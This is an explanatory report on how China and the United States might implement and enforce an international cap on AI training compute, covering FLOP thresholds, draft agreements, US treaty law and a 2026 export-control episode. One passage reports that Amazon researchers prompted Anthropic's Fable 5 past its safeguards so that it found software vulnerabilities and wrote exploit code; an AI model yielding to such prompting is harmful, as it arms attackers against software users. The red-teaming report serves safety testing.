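# Keeping a limit on AI computing power: Chinese state command compared with United States law

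## What is a compute commitment, and what must a government do to keep one?

A compute commitment is a government's promise to another government to limit, report or license the use of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) in its territory. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power used to train or run AI systems. China and the United States lead the world in AI, and researchers who fear what more advanced systems could do have drafted agreements under which both countries would restrain their own developers.

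China and the United States have no agreement in force to limit AI computing power. If they made one, each government would have to turn it into domestic rules that bind companies, agencies and local officials, and then maintain those rules after they became burdensome. China would do this mainly through party and state commands, and the United States mainly through law. Which would do it better is disputed.

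### What the numbers measure

An AI model starts as billions of adjustable numbers with arbitrary values. During a training run, which can last for months, computers show the model examples, measure its errors and adjust the numbers a little each time. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the usual measure of the run's size.

The totals are hard to picture. Take 10²⁴, a one with 24 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second and never slept, they would need about four million years to do 10²⁴ of them. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that serves as a common unit in this field, does roughly 10¹⁵ a second, so 10,000 of them would need a little over a day at full speed. (In practice they would take two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.)

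Compute appeals to people who draft agreements because it is physical. Unlike an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick, the chips for a large training run fill a building, and they pass through very few companies on the way there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced lithography machines used to make them.

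### Reporting runs, capping runs, counting chips

A reporting commitment is the lightest kind. Developers tell their government about training runs above some size, and the government passes the information to the other side. Nobody has to stop anything. A cap on training runs goes further and forbids any run above a stated number of FLOP. A commitment on chips concerns the hardware itself: the government either registers who holds AI chips and where, or limits how many anyone may hold. (A limit on chips is a compute cap too. A register isn't.)

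Drafters add rules on chips largely because breaches of a cap on training runs are hard to detect. The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, with no change visible from outside the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight published proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a maximum size for training runs, while the rest deal with verification and don't specify one. The four that do, all from 2025, are a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. Two of these also limit a cluster's speed. The table converts those limits into H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip.

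| Proposal | No training run above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule for clusters of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

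The strictest cap is a thousand times lower than the loosest. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written for MIRI, an American research institute whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft combines all three kinds of commitment. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the text, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size, and needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s must move into a monitored facility. The cluster limit supports the training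 ban, because 16 H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

That limit is very low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could lawfully train either of them again. They set the limit low on purpose, arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that guessing too high would be worse than guessing too low.

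The number governments choose determines whom they have to police. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, would affect a few of the richest companies in the world. But sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab may own that many. A government that promised to register every cluster of that size would have to register those of computer science departments, hospitals and start-ups as well as Google's.

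### From signature to compliance

Suppose the two presidents signed a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP. The signature alone would change nothing in any data centre.

Each state would first have to consent to the agreement in the way its constitution prescribes. In the United States, that could require approval by two-thirds of the senators present, by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, or by the president alone, depending on the form of the agreement. Because the agreement would bind states and not the companies that own the chips, each state would then need a domestic rule that binds those companies and an agency with the power to apply it. The MIRI draft obliges each signatory to create or empower such an agency but does not specify how.

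The agency then has to find the compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Finding where the chips are is harder than finding who owns them. Epoch had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

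In the United States, the large holdings of compute belong to private companies, above all Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In China, they belong to private groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but also to state-owned telecom carriers and to computing centres that local governments sponsor. An American agency would therefore have to regulate a few very large companies with very good lawyers, while a Chinese agency would also have to regulate parts of the state itself. Chinese companies also rent some of their compute in data centres abroad. A Chinese promise about compute "in its territory" would not cover that compute unless the drafters explicitly included it.

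Next the agency orders the owners to do something: file a report, move the chips or cancel the run. It must then detect those who don't comply, which is much harder if the threshold covers small facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plant that satellites can pick out. At 1,000 H100s, the coolers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. One automated classifier of satellite images that they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, though the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Their estimate for 10,000 H100s rests on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies can presumably detect more. But owners can also hide facilities deliberately,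 and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a concealed one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than the size at which satellites become useful, so neither country could check the other from orbit. Each would depend on the other government's registers, electricity records, inspectors and informers, and on that government's willingness to use them. A lower cap therefore makes an agreement depend more on what each state can do at home. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these domestic powers out of their analysis, but they warn that legal and commercial obstacles may become a problem before technical ones do.

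Punishing a violation is awkward for a government because the most likely offender is a national champion, which the government may have been counting on to win the AI race. The MIRI draft sets out penalties between states, ranging from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware to sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on a facility. It leaves out fines for companies and jail for executives, which only the company's own government can impose.

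Finally, a government must keep the rule in force and update it. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap that holds capability steady has to come down over time. The MIRI draft lets a joint technical body revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country, and lets its director-general change them in an emergency for up to thirty days. A government that signed would be promising to keep rewriting its domestic rules for decades, at short notice and nearly always in the direction its companies dislike, though it could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

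### Capacity, credibility, durability

Arguments about China and the United States often conflate three qualities that matter to a compute commitment. Implementation capacity is a government's ability to make those under its rule do what it has promised other countries. Credibility is how much reason the other side has to believe the government will keep its promise. Durability is how likely the commitment is to survive a change of leader, party or interest.

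A government can easily meet one of these requirements and fail another. If it can switch off any data centre with a phone call, it has plenty of capacity to enforce a limit, but it can switch the data centre back on just as easily, and a rival who knows this may not believe its commitment. A president might sign in good faith, convince everyone, and then lose in court. A licensing system might work well for three years and be scrapped in the first week of a new administration.

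Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to sign their agreement does not yet exist. We can infer little from this about whether either government could keep a cap once it had one, just as we can infer little about how a person would repay a loan from their refusal to take one out.

### Where the talks stand

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Beijing they discussed "guardrails" for AI but signed nothing (Briefs.co, *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed*, 2026).

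The Washington meeting produced more. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese release, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "AI". Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By 17 November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

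US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda for the November dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

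Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader understanding on AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried does not mention one.

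As of early December 2026, the two countries have not agreed on a compute cap, and they have announced no duty to report training runs or register chips. MIRI proposed reaching its agreement in stages. The countries would first track AI hardware at home, then set up channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel is part of the middle stage, but it would carry news of accidents and not of training runs.

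The United States restricts China's compute without China's consent. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips again, this time including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Such export controls are not compute commitments, because China has promised nothing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

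### Two views of who would deliver

The argument that China is more likely to keep a compute cap is that there are fewer points, from signing the cap to punishing violations, at which it could fail. A cap needs someone who can order a company to stop and be obeyed. In China, the Communist Party stands above the companies, the regulators and the courts. Its leaders do not depend on votes they might lose, no judge will suspend their order, and no election will replace them partway through a ten-year commitment. An American president who signed the same cap would need Congress to make it last, would face the companies in court, and would leave the cap to a successor who might have campaigned against it.

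Parts of this view also appear on the Chinese side. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV from shortly before the September talks. The post argued that if the Americans want to discuss rules, they must first prove that the rules work on their own companies, and it singled out the AI developer Anthropic. The report replies that Washington had already forced Anthropic to take models off the market for weeks. It also guesses that the Chinese Communist Party believes it controls its own laboratories and fears a reckless American laboratory more.

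The opposing view is that an American promise is valuable because it is hard to make. A leader who can impose a cap with one order can lift it with another, perhaps in secret, and no domestic court, newspaper or opposition party will challenge the decision. Getting a promise through Congress is slow and difficult, but it shows that a broad coalition supports the limit. The text is also public law, and rivals, reporters and aggrieved employees all have reasons to expose a breach. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after publicly making a promise and then breaking it.

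The closest thing to an official American version of this doubt came from Bessent, who said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He doubted that Beijing wants to pause, whereas CCTV questioned what Washington can enforce. Evidence that settles one doubt may not affect the other. Proof that Beijing can shut any data centre it likes, for example, would not reassure Bessent.

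## Does a US compute commitment need two-thirds of the Senate?

No, but a commitment that restrained private companies would probably still need Congress to act. The US Constitution describes only one procedure for making an agreement with another country, in which the president negotiates it and two-thirds of the senators present must consent. With all 100 present, 34 senators could block a compute commitment under this procedure. But presidents have used other procedures since the 1790s, and they now use them for nearly all international agreements.

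### The four routes

| Route | Who must approve | Binding in international law | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | the president and two-thirds of the senators present | yes | New START arms treaty, 2010: seven months from submission to vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | the president and ordinary majorities in both houses | yes | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972: four months from signature to approval |
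| Sole executive agreement | the president | yes | can take effect on signature |
| Political commitment | the president | no | can take effect on signature |

An Article II treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can hold hearings or do nothing. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution consenting to ratification. If it passes, the president then ratifies the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the resolution incorporates any treaty amendments the Senate has approved. Senators can therefore reopen a deal that the other country thought was finished.

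Treaties of this kind are now rare. The State Department counted 702 between 1939 and 1989, compared with 11,698 executive agreements, the American term for binding agreements made any other way. These figures appear in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, an extract from a 2026 draft by the American Law Institute, a private body that writes influential summaries of US law. In August 2026, the newest treaty on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list was one with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases, last acted on in January 2025.

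A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses, and Congress can approve it before or after the president makes the deal. The first seems to date from 1792, when Congress let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign postal services. Such an agreement has the same status in international law as an Article II treaty, so China could hold the United States to either. In practice, the Senate threshold is only a little lower than for a treaty, because since 1975 it has generally taken 60 senators to end debate on a bill. That is seven fewer than a treaty needs, but the president also has to win the House.

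Most executive agreements are based at least partly on a statute. According to a study cited in The ALI Adviser, this was true of 88.3% of the international agreements the United States made between 1946 and 1972. Only 5.5% were based on the president's authority alone.

Sole executive agreements rest on the president's authority alone. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) gives recent examples, including a security agreement with Ukraine and one with Italy on protecting classified information. The Supreme Court has accepted that presidents can settle claims against foreign governments this way, but it has never explained in much detail how far the power extends. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that Congress may have more say over an agreement that concerns a power the Constitution assigns to it, and regulating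 commerce is one of those powers. If a president promised on presidential authority alone that Google would not train a model, keeping that promise would be mostly up to Congress. Presidents have tested this limit, as with the 2025 trade deals with Britain and the European Union, which the Congressional Research Service lists among those concluded without advance approval by Congress.

Political commitments need no vote and create no legal obligation, but governments use them for important matters, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to the State Department, the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on 17 June 2026 is also non-binding, as is a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

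*From Treaties to International Commitments* (Galbraith, 2017) describes a case closer to compute, the Basel III accords on financial regulation. The accords are not binding in international law, but American regulators put them into effect using powers Congress had already given them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and older statutes. An informal promise between governments can thus become a binding rule for companies if an agency already has the power to write that rule.

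The boundaries between the routes are unclear. President Obama joined the binding Paris Agreement on climate change without specific approval from Congress, and planned to carry it out with powers that agencies already held. Galbraith argues that avoiding Congress in this way brings other constraints, because American negotiators can then offer only what existing law allows them to deliver. The president's freedom to make a compute commitment alone depends on how much power federal agencies already have over AI companies.

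The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the texts of executive agreements. Since September 2023, this requirement has also covered non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The Secretary must report every month, state the legal basis for each commitment, and publish most texts within 120 days. A compute promise to China would almost certainly have to be reported, because the State Department's criteria include an instrument's importance to relations with another country and its effect on the rights of people in the United States.

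But the act has gaps. The Congressional Research Service says it exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also doesn't explicitly require officials to write down a non-binding promise made orally, so two leaders could make one and Congress might never receive a text. Reports that are required are often late. *International Commitments* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the State Department had missed a deadline for 90 of the 311 agreements and instruments it reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Even a timely report doesn't give Congress a vote on the commitment.

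### From consent to a rule for companies

The State Department told Congress that it expected to need no new law for those 311 commitments, though GAO found that it had not asked the agencies about the non-binding ones. This suggests that the executive branch thinks it can already do most of what the United States promises abroad. A compute cap would probably need a new law, because it would forbid private companies to use their own property in a way that is now legal.

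Some agreements are self-executing, meaning American courts will apply them directly. Others are non-self-executing, meaning Congress must pass implementing legislation before those courts can enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether a ruling by the International Court of Justice was enforceable in American courts. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Nobody disputed that the United States was bound in international law, but the Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American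 courts without legislation from Congress. It also held that the president could not make the ruling enforceable by order, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

A compute treaty could end up in the same position. If 67 senators consented to a cap and Congress passed nothing further, the United States would be obliged to China to keep the cap, but a company that exceeded it could argue in court that no American law forbade the run. The drafters could try to make the treaty self-executing, but fines, prison sentences and money for inspectors would still require legislation, which the House of Representatives must also pass. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the deal and write the domestic rules in a single act.

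Whether Congress may pass such a law is a much easier question. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds that carried out a treaty with Britain, which had acted on Canada's behalf. Missouri argued that birds were a matter for the states. The Court answered that a valid treaty can support legislation that Congress might otherwise have no power to pass.

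*Bond v. United States* (2014) made that answer a little less secure. Prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention after she smeared irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. All nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Six read the law as not covering such a local crime and did not reconsider *Holland*, while the other three would have held that Congress had no power to punish her conduct.

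Neither case seriously threatens a compute cap, because selling AI services and renting out data centres is interstate business, which Congress can regulate with or without a treaty. But *Bond* does show that if Congress wants a rule to reach a university's cluster of 16 H100s, it should say so in the statute rather than copy a broad phrase from the agreement and hope judges read it to cover the cluster.

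### Is a chip an armament?

A 1961 federal law restricts how the president can agree to arms limits. Section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code prohibits any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate" the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless the limit is made by an Article II treaty or Congress authorises it by further legislation.

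An AI chip is a general-purpose component, usually owned by a private company, so on an ordinary reading it is not an armament. Section 2576, in the same chapter of the code, supports this reading. It requires agencies to give the Secretary of State information about programmes involving "armaments" and, in a separate item, about other programmes involving "technology with potential military application". Congress therefore had a phrase for such technology and did not use it in the prohibition.

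The other side can first argue that a cap with no military exemption would limit the models that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could train on their own computers for cyber operations or for choosing targets. People who want a cap usually believe that advanced AI could decide wars, so they would find it awkward to argue that giving it up is militarily insignificant. But the test requires a limit to be militarily significant and also to fall on armed forces or armaments, and plenty of things matter in war (steel, oil, satellites) without being armaments.

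The law would therefore probably not cover a cap that applied only to commercial training runs, though it is much more likely to cover a limit on every AI chip in the country, including those in military data centres. A political commitment would probably be exempt in either case, because it creates no legal obligation. A president could also argue that the law restricts only actions taken under statutes, not agreements that rest on the Constitution alone.

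A court might never settle the point. According to The ALI Adviser, the political branches have done more than the courts to work out which agreements must go to the Senate. The law might be useful mainly as an argument for senators who want a vote, but it would not entitle them to a two-thirds vote, because an ordinary act of Congress satisfies it.

### Three arms-control votes

A compute cap has no precedent, so nuclear arms control is the nearest guide to how Congress might treat one. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists the major arms treaties involving Washington and Moscow since 1945 and the vote on each.

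President Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. He sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate as an Article II treaty, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. He submitted the SALT I Interim Agreement, which put five-year limits on building new missile launchers, to both houses as an executive agreement. It passed 88–2 in the Senate and 329–7 in the House, and the joint resolution became law on 30 September. The Senate vote was well above the two-thirds a treaty needs, so Nixon plainly did not choose this route for lack of Senate support.

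The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions, by 48 votes to 51 on 13 October 1999. Bower (2008) describes the vote as the Clinton presidency's worst foreign policy defeat. Every Democrat who voted supported the treaty, but only 7% of Republicans did. It lacked even a simple majority, so sending it to both houses would not have rescued it.

The Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010. The treaty met more opposition in the final vote than any earlier arms treaty with Moscow that the United States ratified.

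So the gap between a majority and two-thirds decided none of the three outcomes, but it did affect what the president had to concede. Democrats held 57 seats in 2010, and by Kreps and colleagues' count Obama needed at least nine Republicans. He would have needed only three to end debate on an ordinary bill. When he submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. After Republican gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years.

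The timing of a Senate vote can be as unpredictable as the result. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the Senate approved it only in 1990, with no votes against. A 16-year wait would make a FLOP threshold meaningless.

### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues disagree with the common saying that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China. They think Hubert Humphrey, his more dovish opponent in 1968, could have gone too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive". They call the difference the ratification premium, and they argue for it with a mathematical model and four historical cases.

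In the model a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician's satisfaction with the result is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*).

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about winning it. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves. A politician with a low enough *g* would want to cut military spending even if the rival cheated.

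This creates a problem of trust, because the president knows whether the rival is likely to comply and most senators don't. If a hawkish president proposes cuts, senators can infer that the deal is safe, because a hawk would not otherwise want it. They learn very little when a dovish president proposes the same cuts.

A dovish president can get around the problem by winning over a hawkish senator who is an expert on defence and knows the facts. In return, the senator usually gets more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can trust the expert's endorsement even though they know the president made concessions to get it, because the expert would have demanded more to support a bad deal.

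The cases fit reasonably well. To win over his generals on SALT I, Nixon agreed to invest in a new submarine and a new bomber, though his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had meant to do so anyway. President Carter, a dove, signed SALT II in June 1979. Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5% a year in real terms, while Carter had requested 3%. Carter gave way in December and announced about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously, although critics called its verification flimsy. Obama's treaty had similar terms and stronger verification, but it cost $85 billion.

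Four cases can't prove much, and relations with Russia had worsened between Bush's treaty and Obama's. A rival explanation is that Republican senators just wanted to deny Democratic presidents a success. Kreps and colleagues admit that partisanship and hawkishness have identical effects in their model, so the votes are not evidence for one over the other.

Survey experiments provide some independent support. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. Their subjects were members of the public, though, whose views may not matter much here. Just before the New START vote, 83% of Americans told pollsters they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

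The rule may not apply in Beijing. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks have this advantage only where leaders answer to voters, and that doves are better placed to make peace in autocracies. The evidence is two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, each of which paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove.

If the theory holds for compute, President Trump, who has resisted guardrails to protect the American lead, could win Senate approval for a cap with fewer concessions than a president who had campaigned for one. A more dovish president would have to offer something, perhaps more money for military AI or tighter export controls on chips. Moscow seems not to have objected when Carter and Obama backed new weapons to win Senate votes, but Beijing might well object to a concession that further restricted China's supply of chips.

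Companies would also want concessions. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, but many lobby on trade deals, and each may need a concession. A cap that hit Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would be much more like a trade deal in this respect, so hawks would have to make more concessions too.

### Which route suits which commitment

A reporting commitment can start as a political commitment. If developers already report their large training runs to an American agency, or the agency can require them to, the president could agree to exchange summaries with China and begin immediately. If no agency can demand the information, Congress has to grant that power, and it may as well approve the agreement in the same act. A register of chips also raises the question of whether an agency can demand the information, but for many more owners.

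A cap on training runs is best made as a congressional-executive agreement, since it needs a statute in any case. A president might still want an Article II treaty, for instance to show China how broad the support was, but would then need two-thirds of the Senate in addition to the statute.

The cap must come down as algorithms improve, so the statute would have to allow for reductions. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that the executive branch had made with Japan under an existing security treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so partly because the Senate had known the agreement was coming when it consented to the treaty. By the same logic, Congress could approve a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and expressly authorise the president to accept lower ones later. Without that authority, each reduction could require another vote, and affected companies could lobby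 against it.

A limit on how many chips anyone may hold needs Congress for the same reasons. It is also the commitment most likely to count as a limit on armaments, particularly if it covers the military's own data centres. Tradition favours an Article II treaty, because the Senate has handled nearly all the major nuclear agreements that way. The SALT I vote is a good precedent for seeking approval from both houses instead. A president who signed such a limit alone would risk a dispute with Congress over section 2573.

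## Can US law make private companies obey a compute cap?

Congress could require private companies to obey a compute cap, but it hasn't yet. It gave federal agencies their current powers so that they could control exports, foreign ownership and military purchases. A company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips might not trigger any of those powers.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used only a letter to make Anthropic switch off two of the world's most capable models within hours. If the same power covered training, a president could sign a compute cap and begin enforcing it that week.

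### The letter of 12 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the White House had planned a 90-day review but dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

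A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

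The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It switched both models off for everyone that night.

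Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a notice in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation was an odd fit because the letter covered all foreigners worldwide, not just military-intelligence users in those countries.

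The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the technique narrow and later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

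On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether he had followed the act's process for identifying emerging technologies, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington, arguing that the order went beyond every law that could conceivably support it.

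Anthropic itself negotiated, and the Commerce Department restored selected American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

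### From one letter to a licensing system

The episode shows how quickly an order can take effect. A company worth more than $900 billion, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, withdrew its best product three days after launching it, even though it said openly that it thought the order was wrong.

Other developers noticed the letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that month that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal". He also said that such letters don't need sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system that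 is voluntary in name only.

Nobody outside the government and the companies knows what the system requires. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The June dispute set no standard either. According to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado), it ended in a settlement negotiated through private letters, so other companies did not learn what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

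The more serious gap for a compute cap is that the letter covered who could use a finished model and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. The government could try to limit training indirectly by announcing that it would block the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That would remove much of the reason to train one. But a developer can profit from a model it never sells by using it to write code, do research or train smaller models, and those uses worry many supporters of a cap most.

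### Can any existing power stop a training run?

Under the export regulations, an export is a transfer out of the United States or the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside it (a "deemed export"). The June letter already stretched that definition, because when someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer goes to Toronto. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that in 2016 it said potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

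The government's best reply is that access can give away some of a model's capabilities through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts software in machine-readable form, even though a patient engineer can reverse-engineer that too. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law may not cover such use.

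A training run is even less like an export. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas with American staff and kept it there, nothing would leave the country and no foreigner would receive anything. The Commerce Department could regulate the run only through its staff. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, better than anything else about AI. The department could therefore require a licence before a Chinese or Canadian engineer handled them. This requirement would hurt American developers, who rely heavily on foreign researchers, but a company that could staff the run with citizens and permanent residents could still go ahead.

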